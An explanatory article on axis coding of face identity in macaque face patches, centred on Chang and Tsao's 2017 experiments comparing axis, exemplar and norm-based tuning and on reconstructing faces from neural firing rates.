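# Axis coding of face identity in macaque face patches

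## Face patches, face space and three ways a neuron could encode a face

Axis coding describes how neurons in the macaque brain represent the identity of a face. Several small regions of the macaque's temporal lobe consist mostly of neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. Under axis coding, each of these neurons has one direction in a space of facial features, and its firing rate (the number of electrical impulses, or spikes, it emits per second) depends only on how far along that direction a face lies. No single neuron represents a particular person, but a few hundred together determine a face's position in the space, which identifies the face.

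Axis coding took its present form when Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, reported that a face patch neuron fires in proportion to a face's projection onto a single axis. Two older ideas were that a neuron is tuned to one stored face, or that its firing reflects how far a face departs from the average. Distinguishing between the three requires some geometry and a way to find comparable neurons in different animals.

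### The face patches

Physiologists have recorded from face-selective neurons in monkeys since the early 1980s, but for two decades they had no map showing where to put the electrode. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) provided one by tracking the changes in blood flow that accompany neural activity while a monkey looks at pictures of faces and, at other times, of bodies, hands, fruit, gadgets and scrambled patterns. The areas where the signal is reliably larger for faces form six face patches along each temporal lobe: one posterior lateral (PL), two middle (middle lateral, ML, and middle fundus, MF) and three anterior (anterior fundus, AF; anterior lateral, AL; anterior medial, AM). The fundus is the floor of a fold in the cortex.

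Freiwald and Tsao (2010), in *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, recorded neurons in four of the six face patches. They pooled two of the patches, ML and MF, as ML/MF because they were so similar. In ML/MF, 97 percent of the visually responsive neurons were face-selective. They then showed the monkeys 200 photographs of 25 unfamiliar people, each in eight head orientations, including full profile, half profile, frontal and the back of the head.

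The patches differed in how head orientation affected their neurons' responses. Neurons in ML/MF were view-specific. One, for example, fired to left profiles and hardly at all to right ones. Only 19 percent of ML/MF cells changed their firing significantly with the person shown. In AL, neurons that fired to a left profile fired almost as strongly to the mirror-image right profile (92 percent as strongly, on average, among profile-selective cells). Identity affected 45 percent of cells in AL and 73 percent in AM, where head orientation mattered little. The pattern of firing across AM neurons for person 7 in left profile was closer to the pattern for person 7 looking up than to the pattern for person 12 in left profile.

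The timing of responses supports the idea that the patches process faces in sequence. Responses began on average 88 milliseconds after the picture appeared in ML/MF, 104 in AL and 124 in AM. If ML/MF drove AM directly, AM should start responding at about the same time as AL, so Freiwald and Tsao argued for a relay through AL. But view-tolerant information about identity kept building up in AL and AM well after the first burst of firing, which suggests that signals also circulate within and between the patches rather than only passing forward.

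Two of the example AM neurons did not respond to any face in the standard test set but fired strongly to just two of the 25 people, in nearly every view of them. Such cells look very much like detectors for particular individuals. Freiwald and Tsao sketched a model in which each neuron at the final stage pools all the views of one person. They noted that the less selective AM neurons also carried view-tolerant information about identity.

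What the neurons respond to is one matter and whether the monkey needs them is another. According to *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, silencing ML on one side of the brain with the drug muscimol impaired the detection of faces, even though the monkeys could move their eyes freely and the other eleven patches were untouched. Detecting a face is easier than knowing whose it is, and on identity the causal evidence is thinner. Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, point to an older experiment in which surgeons removed the superior temporal sulcus, the fold that holds most of the monkey's face-selective cortex, on both sides. The effect on recognising individuals was small. (The surgery would probably have spared AM, which lies outside the fold.)

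### Face space

In psychology, *A Unified Account of the Effects of Distinctiveness, Inversion, and Race* (Valentine, 1991) proposed treating each face as a point in a space whose dimensions are whatever properties distinguish faces. Similar faces lie close together. The average face sits at the origin, where faces are densest, and distinctive faces lie further out with few neighbours. Valentine deliberately left the dimensions open, and they might be as concrete as the distance between the eyes or as global as age (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014, *Face-space*).

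People recognise distinctive faces more accurately than typical ones. Face space explains this because distinctive faces have fewer other faces nearby to be confused with. It also predicts that turning a photograph upside down should impair recognition of typical faces more than distinctive ones, and Valentine confirmed this when he tested it. In this account, inversion adds error to the position at which a viewer encodes the face, and the same error causes more confusion where faces are crowded.

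Experiments on neurons require explicit dimensions, which researchers usually define with principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a large set of faces varies most. For instance, Cao, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Neural Representation of Faces in the Human Brain*, used software that describes a face by 50 components of shape and 50 of skin texture. Each face is then a list of 100 numbers, and the average face is 100 zeros. An experimenter can also pick any point in the space and draw the corresponding face.

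Almost no face is close to the average on every feature at once, although drawings of face space on paper can suggest otherwise. If 50 features vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, a randomly chosen face lies about seven units from the average (the square root of 50), give or take less than one. This matters for choosing between codes.

### Exemplar, norm-based and axis coding

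Valentine proposed two versions of face space. In the norm-based version, the observer encodes a face as a vector from the average face, with its direction giving the identity and its length the distinctiveness. The exemplar version has no stored average, and recognition depends on the distance between the new face and the individual faces in memory. The two versions were hard to distinguish in behavioral experiments because they make similar predictions about behavior. Single-neuron recordings can distinguish them better because each version, applied to a neuron, implies a different tuning curve.

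An exemplar neuron has a stored face and fires less the farther the presented face is from it. A norm-based neuron's firing depends on the distance from the average face; in the usual version, it is lowest at the average and rises in every direction. An axis-coding neuron's firing depends instead on the projection of the face onto the neuron's preferred axis, which is the point where a perpendicular dropped from the face meets that axis.

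Each scheme predicts how a neuron's response changes along two straight lines through the average face. The first runs along the preferred axis for an axis neuron, or towards the stored face for an exemplar neuron. The second is at right angles to the first.

| Scheme | Response depends on | Along the first line | Along the orthogonal line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplar | Distance from a stored face | A peak at the stored face | A lower peak, at the point nearest the stored face |
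| Norm-based | Distance from the average face | A V, lowest at the average | The same V |
| Axis | Projection onto the preferred axis | A ramp from one extreme to the other | Flat |

Elson, Schluppeck and Johnston (2023), in *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex*, use "norm-based" more broadly, for any code centred on the average face, including ramps that pass through the average as well as V-shaped responses. Only the V-shaped kind is an alternative to axis coding, and even then the two may not be mutually exclusive, since the same neurons can show a ramp and a V at different moments of one response.

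This comparison depends mostly on the orthogonal line. A ramp along the first line is weak evidence for axis coding, because an exemplar neuron also produces one if its stored face is extreme enough. Let ordinary faces run from −1 to 1 on each of two features, and put the stored face at 10 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Moving a face from −1 to 1 along the first feature shortens its distance to the stored face from 11 to 9. Moving it from 0 to 1 along the second lengthens the distance from 10 to about 10.05, a change too small for any recording to detect. The neuron would therefore look like an axis neuron along both lines. But a monkey could never meet a face that extreme, so it would make little sense to say that the neuron stores a particular individual. A fair test has to limit exemplars to plausible faces and then look for a bend in the response along the orthogonal directions.

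An experiment that used only random faces could miss norm-based coding. In 50 dimensions, random faces all lie at nearly the same distance from the average face, so a norm-based neuron would respond about equally to all of them. Its V-shaped tuning shows up when the experimenter deliberately moves a face through the average.

### Early evidence for populations and ramps

The extreme form of exemplar coding is the "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires for only one person. Rossion and Taubert call it a straw man that physiologists in this field never took seriously, and the older recordings support this view fairly well. Rolls, Treves and Tovee describe face neurons in the monkey temporal lobe that typically respond to several faces in a set. Young and Yamane (1992), in *Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex*, analysed the firing of many such neurons together and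 found that the population carried the information. In the anterior inferotemporal cortex, the part of the temporal lobe where AM lies, that information concerned the physical properties of the faces. Physically similar faces evoked similar patterns of firing, and two axes accounted for most of the variation. However, these axes describe the whole population and do not show what any one neuron computes. A population of broadly tuned exemplar neurons would also produce similar patterns for similar faces.

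Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, used cartoon faces to examine single neurons more closely. Cartoons are useful because a few numbers specify them completely, and neurons in the middle face patch responded to them 83 percent as strongly as to photographs. The team varied 19 of these numbers, including the aspect ratio of the face, the size of the irises and the slant of the eyebrows. Each had eleven possible values, and the computer redrew the face with new random values every 117 milliseconds.

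Of 272 neurons, 90 percent were tuned to at least one feature, and these were tuned to 2.8 features on average and eight at most. The tuning curves were mostly ramps. Sixty-two percent peaked at an extreme value of the feature, and two thirds of those had their minimum at the opposite extreme. The ramps continued beyond the range of real faces, to eyes almost merged into one or pushed out to the edges of the face, for example. Minima near the middle of the range were rare, which counts against V-shaped norm-based coding in this patch, at least for these stimuli.

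Freiwald and colleagues also tested how a neuron combines two features. Adding the two separate tuning curves predicted the joint response well (an average correlation of 0.88), and multiplying them did slightly better (0.89). Axis coding predicts additive ramps. So by 2009 there was already a good case for something like axis coding in the middle of the system, based on features the experimenters had chosen by hand. It was still unclear whether the same was true of AM, where the sparse responses of cells looked much like exemplar coding.

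### The axis equation

The axis model fits on one line:

r = g(c·f + c0)

Here r is the neuron's firing rate. The face is f, a list of feature values (f1, f2, and so on) measured from the average face. The neuron has its own list c, with one weight per feature. The dot product c·f multiplies each feature value by its weight and adds up the results: c1f1 + c2f2 + … . The direction of c is the preferred axis, and the length of c sets how steeply the response changes along that axis. The constant c0 is added to the dot product, and the function g turns the total into a firing rate. For the average face, every feature is zero, so the neuron fires at g(c0).

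The function g need not be linear. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so g has to flatten out somewhere, and it may also curve upwards or saturate. People call the axis model linear because the projection c·f is linear. The neuron's response depends on the face only through this projection, so two faces with the same projection get the same response whatever the shape of g.

If g is exponential, adding inside the brackets becomes multiplying outside them, so the model is consistent with the small advantage of multiplication in the cartoon data. A curved g can also explain sparse cells. If g stays at zero until the projection is about 1.4 standard deviations above its mean, and projections follow a bell curve, about 8 percent of faces exceed the threshold, or two people in 25. The neuron would look like a detector for two individuals even though it only projects faces onto an axis, so counting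 how many people make a neuron fire cannot distinguish the two schemes.

An example with two features and two neurons shows how the code works. Let the features be face width and the distance between the eyes, both in standard deviations from the average, and let g leave its input unchanged. Neuron A has weights (4, 3), neuron B has weights (0, 5), and both fire at 20 spikes per second to the average face:

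rA = 20 + 4 × width + 3 × eye distance

rB = 20 + 5 × eye distance

| Face | Width | Eye distance | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | −1 | 23 | 15 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 23 | 25 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 27 | 25 |

P is a wide face with close-set eyes, and Q is a face of average width with eyes far apart. Neuron A fires at 23 spikes per second in response to both. The step from P to Q is −1.5 in width and +2 in eye distance, which changes A's weighted sum by −6 + 6 = 0. This step lies in A's null space, the set of all directions orthogonal to its preferred axis. The null space is a line when there are two features and has 49 dimensions when there are 50, so every axis neuron responds equally to a large range of different faces.

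The two neurons together can identify the face. Suppose an unknown face makes A fire at 27 and B at 25. B's equation gives the eye distance, (25 − 20)/5 = 1. Putting that into A's equation gives the width, (27 − 20 − 3)/4 = 1, so the face is S. The same algebra works for any number of features, provided there are at least as many neurons as features and their axes point in sufficiently different directions. Real neurons are noisy, so in practice it takes more of them.

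### Axis coding and axis alignment

In this example, neuron B seems to measure the distance between the eyes, and neuron A responds to a mixture of two features that has no obvious name. The firing rates are not evidence that only B carries a meaningful feature.

Turn the coordinate axes by about 37 degrees and describe the same faces by two new features:

u = 0.8 × width + 0.6 × eye distance

v = −0.6 × width + 0.8 × eye distance

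In these coordinates the same two neurons obey

rA = 20 + 5u

rB = 20 + 3u + 4v

Neuron A now responds only to u, and neuron B responds to a mixture of u and v. Face S has coordinates u = 1.4 and v = 0.2, and the neurons still fire at 27 and 25. A's response gives u = (27 − 20)/5 = 1.4, and B's then gives v = (25 − 20 − 4.2)/4 = 0.2. Rotating the axes back returns a width of 1 and an eye distance of 1. Rotating the faces and the weights together never changes their dot products, so the responses, the null spaces and the accuracy of decoding stay the same.

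Axis coding is therefore the claim that a neuron's response ramps along one direction and is flat along orthogonal directions, whichever direction the ramp follows. Axis alignment is the further claim that this preferred axis coincides with one separately meaningful feature. A population could have perfect axis coding without any alignment. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, She, Benna and colleagues (2024) also call the axis code "linear mixed selectivity", a name that rightly suggests an axis can combine several features. Accurate reconstruction of a face from neural activity is not evidence for alignment, because the reconstruction would be just as accurate after the rotation.

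Evidence for alignment instead requires a set of features that are plausibly meaningful for reasons independent of the neurons, and preferred axes that fall on those features more often than random axes would. In the cartoon experiment, neurons were tuned to an average of 2.8 of the 19 features, which looks selective and may hint that their axes do not point in random directions. But a weight has to be fairly large to pass a significance test, so a neuron that mixes many features could also appear tuned to only a few. The count also depends on how the experimenters divided the face into features. A neuron whose axis was "large irises in a narrow face" would count as tuned to two features in their scheme, but to one in a scheme that included that combination as a feature.

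## The 2017 experiment that tested axis coding

By 2010, recordings from the two ends of the face patch system seemed to disagree, with ramp-shaped tuning in the middle patches and what looked like stored exemplars in AM. Chang and Tsao recorded from both places using one large set of realistic faces whose coordinates they knew exactly, so they could measure how a neuron's firing changed along its preferred axis and at right angles to it. The measurement at right angles was decisive, and nobody had made it in these patches before.

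### A 50-dimensional space of realistic faces

Cartoon faces have known coordinates but lack most of the detail of real faces, while photographs have the detail but no coordinates. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces* (2019), Tsao credits Le Chang, then a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory, with solving this by borrowing the active appearance model from computer vision. Cootes, Edwards and Taylor had used the model in *Active Appearance Models* (1998) to interpret a picture of a face by synthesising a matching one.

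The model describes where the parts of a face are separately from what they look like. An older method, eigenfaces, applies principal component analysis directly to the pixels of photographs, which works poorly when faces differ in shape. If one person's eyes sit ten pixels higher than another's, averaging the two photographs produces a blur with four pale eyes instead of a face with eyes at an intermediate height. Most points in a space of eigenfaces are similar blurs that do not look like a real person.

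Chang and Tsao built their space in three steps:

1. They took frontal photographs of 200 people from a public database and marked 58 landmarks on each by hand, around the face and its features. Every landmark has a horizontal and a vertical position, so 116 numbers describe the shape of a face.
2. They averaged the 200 shapes and smoothly warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average. In the warped pictures all the eyes, noses and mouths line up, and only the pattern of light and dark differs from person to person. The brightness of 17,304 pixels describes this "appearance".
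3. They ran principal component analysis once on the shapes and once on the appearances, and kept the first 25 components of each.

Each face is then described by 50 numbers. To draw a face from its numbers, the computer starts with the average face, adds the changes in appearance and then moves the landmarks. When Chang and Tsao redrew the original 200 people this way, the results strongly resembled the photographs. Most components change several parts of the face together. The first shape component, for example, changes the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes. Cootes and colleagues had combined shape and appearance in a further analysis because the two are partly correlated. Chang and Tsao kept them separate, which let them test whether a neuron responded more to shape or to appearance.

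They then drew 2,000 random faces from the space. Each coordinate followed a bell curve with variance proportional to its variance across the 200 real faces, and the shape coordinates as a group varied as much as the appearance coordinates. In their units, a typical face is a distance of about 1 from the average face.

The space contains only the kinds of variation present in the photographs. These came from FEI, a university in Brazil, and show mainly its students and staff, aged 19 to 40. The synthetic faces have neutral expressions, and none are children or monkeys. Chang and Tsao expected that smiles or monkey faces would add axes without changing the coding scheme. They may well be right, but their experiment did not test this.

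### Finding a neuron's preferred axis

Two male macaques kept their eyes on a small spot in return for juice while faces appeared for 150 milliseconds each, with 150 milliseconds of grey screen in between. At that rate, showing all 2,000 faces once took ten minutes. The monkeys saw the full set three to five times for each neuron, so the electrode had to stay beside the same cell for at least half an hour.

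Chang and Tsao first screened each neuron with 16 photographs of faces and 80 of other objects, and kept it only if it responded more than about twice as strongly to the faces. This left 205 neurons, 106 in ML/MF and 99 in AM. Of these, 115 came from one monkey and 90 from the other.

Rossion and Taubert object to the experiment's use of human faces. Monkeys in laboratory studies need hundreds of training trials before they can tell even other monkeys' faces apart better than chance, and there is no evidence that they are experts on human faces. The monkeys in this experiment only had to look at a spot, so it does not show whether they recognised anyone. It can show how these neurons' firing depends on the geometry of a face, which is what the rival coding schemes disagree about.

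To find each neuron's preferred axis, Chang and Tsao computed its spike-triggered average (STA), the average of all the faces shown, with each face weighted by the number of spikes it evoked. If f1 is the list of 50 coordinates of the first face and r1 is the spike count between 50 and 300 milliseconds after it appeared, and so on for the rest, then

STA = (r1f1 + r2f2 + … + r2000f2000) / (r1 + r2 + … + r2000)

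Neuron A from the earlier example, with weights of 4 for face width and 3 for eye distance, shows why this works. Present four faces, each one standard deviation from the average on one feature:

| Width | Eye distance | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| −1 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 | 1 | 23 |
| 0 | −1 | 17 |

The spikes add up to 80. The STA has a width of (24 − 16)/80 = 0.1 and an eye distance of (23 − 17)/80 = 0.075. The ratio of width to eye distance is 4 to 3, so the STA points along the neuron's preferred axis, even though the calculation did not use the neuron's weights.

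*Spike-triggered neural characterization* (Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues, 2006) sets out the conditions under which the method gives correct results. One is that the neuron's response function must shift the average. If a neuron fires equally to a face and to its opposite, the two contributions cancel. A norm-based neuron with a V-shaped response would fire at the same rate to all four faces in the table, so its STA would be zero on both features and the method could not detect its tuning, however strong.

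The other condition is that the stimuli vary equally in all directions. Chang and Tsao's faces followed bell curves, but they varied more along some dimensions than others, which tilts the STA towards the dimensions with the most variation. If the widths in the table were 2 and −2, the neuron would fire at 28 and 12, and the STA would be 0.4 for width and 0.075 for eye distance, much too close to a pure width axis. Chang and Tsao's formula doesn't correct for this. It is hard to tell from the random faces alone how far their axes were tilted, but a later part of the experiment provides a check.

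### Ramps along oblique axes

When Chang and Tsao sorted the 2,000 faces by their position along a neuron's STA, the firing rate rose from a minimum at one extreme to a maximum at the other. They found these ramps consistently in both ML/MF and AM. A neuron with an extreme exemplar would also produce such ramps, so the ramps alone do little to distinguish axis coding from exemplar coding.

The axes differed between the two stages of the system, with most ML/MF neurons tuned more to shape and most AM neurons more to appearance. Chang and Tsao measured this by comparing the length of the shape part of each neuron's STA (S) with the length of the appearance part (A). Their index, (S − A)/(S + A), runs from −1 for a neuron tuned only to appearance to 1 for one tuned only to shape. The index was stable, as values computed from separate halves of the faces had a correlation of 0.89.

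This fits what Freiwald and Tsao had found about head orientation. A small turn of the head moves the landmarks but barely changes the complexion and eyebrows, so a neuron that is mostly insensitive to shape will respond similarly after the turn. Its response should also change little under other distortions, such as stretching a photograph sideways, and people do recognise faces in stretched photographs without much trouble.

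Neurons were significantly tuned to an average of 6.1 of the 50 dimensions, with a range of 0 to 17. Chang and Tsao counted tuning along a dimension as significant if it was stronger than in 990 of 1,000 repeats of the analysis in which they shifted the spikes by a random amount of time. With 50 dimensions and a 1 percent threshold, about half a significant dimension per neuron would be expected by chance.

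The 50 coordinates are the experimenters' way of describing a face, and a neuron's axis generally runs obliquely between them. The axes of different neurons also point in many directions. When Chang and Tsao applied principal component analysis to the STAs of the AM neurons that preferred appearance, 47 components were significant. Olena (2017), in *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, quotes Tsao as saying that "each neuron is projecting a different axis". Some press accounts instead matched each cell to a single coordinate or feature. Fierce Electronics' *Researchers Crack the Brain's Facial-Recognition Code* reported that each cell "was tuned to one of the 50 axes previously identified", and a news story in Scientific American compared the cells to a set of dials, with each cell's firing rate corresponding to a separate facial feature. If so, the average number of dimensions per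 cell should have been close to one.

The figure of 6.1 does not rule out axis alignment, though, because the count depends on the experimenters' choice of coordinates, as it did with the cartoon features. Those coordinates are only the directions in which 200 photographs happened to vary most.

### Flat tuning in the null space

The 2,000 random faces can reveal the peak that exemplar coding predicts in a neuron's null space, but they can't reveal a ramp there. The component of the STA along any direction is proportional to the covariance between the neuron's firing rate and the faces' positions along that direction. In a direction orthogonal to the STA, this covariance is zero, so the best-fitting straight line through the responses is level however the neuron encodes faces. Evidence for axis coding therefore has to come from the absence of a bend in the responses rather than from a level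 line.

Chang and Tsao looked for the bend in AM first. They used only the 25 appearance dimensions, since neurons that tolerate changes in shape would have flat tuning along the shape dimensions under any coding scheme. For each neuron they generated 2,000 random directions, made them orthogonal to the STA and kept the 300 along which the faces varied most. They averaged the tuning curves over these directions, fitted a bell curve to the result and divided its height at a distance of 0.67 from the centre by its height at the centre, so a ratio of 1 means flat tuning.

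The curves were almost flat. To see how flat exemplar coding would make them, Chang and Tsao simulated a counterpart for each neuron. Each counterpart stored one of the 200 real faces and fired less the farther the presented face was from it. Firing to few faces can by itself make a neuron's tuning curve bend more sharply, so they matched each counterpart's sparseness to the real neuron's. They also matched the noise. The simulated neurons had clear bell-shaped tuning. A second kind of simulated neuron, which stored 81 pictures of one person (nine views in nine positions) and responded according to the most similar picture, also had clear bell-shaped tuning. Real AM neurons had flatter tuning than both kinds of simulated neuron, whether they fired to many faces or to very few.

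Flat curves could mislead if some directions in the space do not affect any neuron in AM, because including those directions would dilute a real bend. Chang and Tsao repeated the analysis in a space built from the neurons' own axes, with each direction scaled by how strongly the population represented it, and the difference from the simulations remained.

An exemplar neuron might also weight some differences more heavily than others. If it weights one direction much more heavily than the rest, the faces that make it fire equally form a long ellipsoid around the exemplar, and its tuning along the long sides is shallow. Chang and Tsao simulated exemplar neurons that weighted one direction up to eight times as heavily as the others, but the tuning of AM neurons was still flatter. A more lopsided exemplar neuron could presumably match them. But as the ratio grows, the neuron's response depends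 more and more on position along a single direction, so it effectively becomes an axis neuron.

Adaptation could also have flattened a central peak in the neurons' responses. Neurons in this part of the brain respond less to things seen often, and in a bell-shaped distribution the most frequent values are in the middle. Chang and Tsao compared responses after a face far from the average along the relevant axis with responses after a face near it, and found no difference, including when they considered two preceding faces at a time. They could do this for only 47 of the AM neurons. The comparison also tests only the effect of the last face or two, so it would not detect slow adaptation over half an hour of faces.

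In the shape dimensions, neurons in ML/MF also had ramp-shaped tuning along the STA and flat tuning orthogonal to it. The two stages seem to share one coding scheme but use different axes.

### Faces engineered for a single neuron

Tsao describes in Scientific American how the idea of the null space came up. At a meeting in Ascona, Switzerland, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga asked how the face patch neurons related to the cells that his team had found in the human medial temporal lobe, one of which responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. That night, Tsao realised that each neuron should respond identically to a series of different-looking people. Quiroga had independently reached the same conclusion by breakfast, and they bet a bottle of wine on the outcome.

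The test required new faces for each neuron, drawn while the electrode was still recording from it. After the usual 2,000 faces, Chang and Tsao computed the neuron's STA and the direction in appearance, orthogonal to the STA, along which faces varied most. They took 12 evenly spaced positions along each, from −1.2 to 1.2, and drew a face for each of the 144 combinations. A typical random face is at a distance of 1 from the average, but that distance is spread over 50 dimensions, so a face 1.2 away along a single axis looks extreme.

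Across 22 neurons, firing varied strongly along the spike-triggered average (STA), while variation along the orthogonal direction averaged only 8.5 percent as much. Tsao later wrote that all the faces along the orthogonal axis evoked exactly the same response. That slightly overstates the result, but 8.5 percent is small for noisy neurons.

This is better evidence than the flat curves from the random faces because the responses to the 144 faces were not used to compute the STA, so this time they could have sloped along the orthogonal direction. We would expect such a slope if uneven variation among the random faces had tilted the STA far from the neuron's true axis, since the supposedly orthogonal direction would then lie partly along that axis.

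The 144 faces also pass close to the average, where V-shaped tuning would have its minimum. Leopold and colleagues reported such tuning in the anterior temporal lobe in 2006, though they didn't target AM, and Chang and Tsao's results conflict with theirs. But the results from the 22 neurons don't rule out norm-based neurons elsewhere in the population, because a neuron with purely V-shaped tuning would have had no reliable STA to build faces around. Chang and Tsao also counted spikes over a quarter of a second, and *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) has since reported that the axis for faces changes about 100 milliseconds after a picture appears.

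For most neurons, the engineered faces sampled one of 49 orthogonal directions. The random faces covered many more directions but didn't extend as far along them. Each test partly makes up for the other's weakness, and I see no obvious way for an ordinary exemplar neuron to pass both.

### Why a sparse neuron can fire to people who look nothing alike

The null space also explains the AM neurons that had looked like detectors for individuals. One neuron in the 2017 recordings fired strongly to only three of a set of 25 synthetic faces, and those three did not obviously resemble each other. Chang and Tsao plotted its responses to all the faces along two dimensions, the STA and a direction orthogonal to it. The neuron was nearly silent for faces below a certain point along the STA and fired for faces beyond it, regardless of their position in the orthogonal direction. The three faces were all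 far out along the STA but far apart in the null space.

Chang and Tsao call such faces metamers, a term from the study of colour for physically different lights that look the same. Almost every neuron they recorded had face metamers. A true detector for one person should not have any, so they concluded that the face patches contain no such detectors. They recorded 205 neurons, so they could have missed a rare kind of cell. The monkeys also did not know any of these people, and She and colleagues point out that all the early evidence for the axis code came from unfamiliar faces.

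### Predicting responses to new faces

Besides the qualitative finding of flat tuning, Chang and Tsao measured how much of a neuron's response each model could predict. They used 32 neurons for which they had shown 100 of the faces ten times as often as the other 1,900. They fitted each model to the responses to the 1,900 faces and tested it on the responses to the 100.

The axis model projected each face onto an axis and passed the result through a cubic curve. The exemplar model instead passed each face's distance from a stored face through a cubic curve. Apart from the curve, each model had 50 parameters to fit, so neither was more flexible. Chang and Tsao required the stored face to lie within a distance of 2 from the average face, as all 200 real faces did. This limit prevented the exemplar model from approximating an axis model.

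A neuron's response varies a little each time the same face is shown, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. To estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, Chang and Tsao used the average response in half of the repetitions to predict the average in the other half, and corrected for the smaller amount of data in each half.

| Model | Variance explained | Share of noise ceiling |
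|---|---|---|
| Axis, shape and appearance features | 56.9% | 80% |
| Exemplar, shape and appearance features | 41.7% | 59% |
| Axis, 100 eigenface features | 31.1% | 44% |
| Units of a face-recognition network | 30.2% | 42% |
| Noise ceiling | 71.1% | 100% |

The exemplar model does better than one might expect of a wrong theory because random faces make its predictions resemble those of the axis model. The squared distance between a face f and an exemplar e is |f|² + |e|² − 2e·f. For a given neuron, |e| is fixed. Random faces all lie at about the same distance from the average, so |f| is nearly fixed too, and the distance depends almost entirely on e·f, a projection onto an axis. The 15-point gap between the models comes mainly from the remaining variation in |f|.

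Switching to eigenfaces reduced the axis model's explained variance by more than that, 26 points, even though only the features had changed. (With 50 eigenfaces the model explained 29.9 percent, and with 200 it overfitted and dropped to 22.8.) So the claim that these neurons project faces onto an axis depends heavily on the space in which the axis is drawn. This partly answers Rossion and Taubert's complaint that Chang and Tsao never established what would make their approach fail, since a poor choice of face features does. Their more pointed question, whether a space built from pictures of round fruit would have worked equally well, remained open.

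The result for the network deserves less weight. Chang and Tsao trained a small convolutional network to identify 500 people across different views and positions, then predicted each neuron's firing from a weighted sum of 52 randomly chosen units in its final layer. Predictions from 100 or 200 units were worse because of overfitting. The network was modest even for 2017, and later studies compared the active appearance model with much stronger networks.

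Chang and Tsao also analysed the network's final units as if they were neurons. The axis model explained 80.0 percent of the variance in their activity, and the exemplar model explained 67.5 percent. The units were also tuned more to appearance than to shape, as AM neurons are. The network had not been given the axes of the face space, and its task was to name individuals, which exemplar tuning might seem to suit better. Learning to recognise faces may therefore tend to produce an axis code, although one small network is weak evidence for this.

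### Profile faces

To see how an axis code could produce the view tolerance of AM neurons, Chang and Tsao built a second face space from full-profile photographs of the same 200 people. They then used linear regression to match its coordinates to those of the frontal space, so that the same 50 numbers specified both a frontal face and that person's expected profile.

They recorded from 46 AM neurons while showing the monkeys faces from both spaces in random order, then computed one STA per space for each neuron. Across neurons, the weights on the appearance dimensions were highly correlated between the two views. For example, a neuron that fired more to a certain complexion from the front also tended to fire more to it from the side. The match between views was closer in neurons that preferred appearance than in those that preferred shape. Tuning to profiles was again ramp-shaped.

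This suggests a fairly simple account of view tolerance, in which the neuron projects each view of a face onto a corresponding axis and does not need to store a collection of views. The account does not explain how earlier stages bring the two views into correspondence, which Chang and Tsao did by regression. They also tested only frontal and full-profile views, and the orientations in between might not line up as well.

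### Simulated advantages of an axis code

Chang and Tsao used simulations to explore why the brain might use axes rather than exemplars. They trained a one-layer network to pick out each of 200 faces from the activity of 200 input units. They tuned the units either to distance from a face or to projection onto an axis, and varied the number of dimensions in the face space.

Exemplar units did better when the space had few dimensions. The network could only separate faces with straight boundaries through the activity of its inputs. Among points scattered on a plane, no straight line separates a point in the middle from all the points around it, but a unit tuned to distance can separate it with a circle. In spaces with many dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always separate a single point from the rest, and above six dimensions the two codes performed about equally well.

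With only ten input units, the axis code produced fewer errors than the exemplar code in spaces of more than three dimensions. Chang and Tsao compare this with colour, which one can represent with a separate cell for each shade, such as periwinkle or chartreuse, or with three cells for the amounts of red, green and blue. The axis code also did better above three dimensions when they added noise with 2.4 times the standard deviation of the signal. The network had learned to identify a face by combining many axis units, so independent noise partly averaged out, whereas with exemplar units it relied mostly on the one unit that matched the face.

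These results depend on the task and on a linear readout, and an advantage in a simulation is only a possible reason why evolution or learning produced this code. A linear code is also useful for more than identifying people. Other brain areas can use a weighted sum to read any direction in face space, for example to judge a person's sex or notice that a familiar face looks different today. The same property allowed Chang and Tsao to reconstruct faces from the recordings.

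Exemplar units would be easy to build from axis units with a softmax function, which exaggerates the largest of a set of values and suppresses the rest. Chang and Tsao were therefore surprised to find no sign of exemplar units, even in AM at the end of the system. They proposed that the face patches measure faces and that later areas, perhaps the hippocampus, identify them.

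## Reconstructing faces from a few hundred neurons

If a face patch neuron's firing rate is a weighted sum of facial features, then the firing rates of enough neurons determine the features, and a computer can draw the face from those features. Chang and Tsao did this with the 205 neurons from the 2017 experiment. The pictures strongly resemble the faces the monkeys had seen, but they are weaker evidence for axis coding than they appear.

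### Inverting the axis equation

Ignoring the curved function g, a neuron's firing rate is the dot product of its weights with the features of the face, plus a constant. Stacking the equations for all the neurons gives

R = SF + C

Here R is the column of 205 firing rates evoked by one face, F is the column of the face's 50 feature values, and C holds the 205 constants. S is a table of weights with one row per neuron and one column per feature.

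To decode a face, one solves these equations for F. For neurons A and B from the earlier example, with weights of (4, 3) and (0, 5) for face width and eye distance, the solution is

width = 0.25 × rA − 0.15 × rB − 2

eye distance = 0.2 × rB − 4

Firing rates of 27 and 25 give a width of 1 and an eye distance of 1, as before. *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas* (Bao and Tsao, 2018) gives the general form as F = T′R + C′, where the table T′ undoes the effect of S.

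Neuron B has a weight of −0.15 in the equation for width, although its firing doesn't depend on width. The term subtracts the part of A's firing that comes from eye distance. The weights of a fitted decoder are therefore a poor guide to what each neuron is tuned to, and *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) cautions against reading them directly.

Two neurons are enough in this example because there are only two features. In a 50-dimensional space, one neuron's firing rate leaves 49 dimensions of possible faces, and each further neuron with an independent axis removes one more. After 49 such neurons, a line of different faces would still produce the same firing rates, and a fiftieth neuron with an independent axis narrows that line to a single face.

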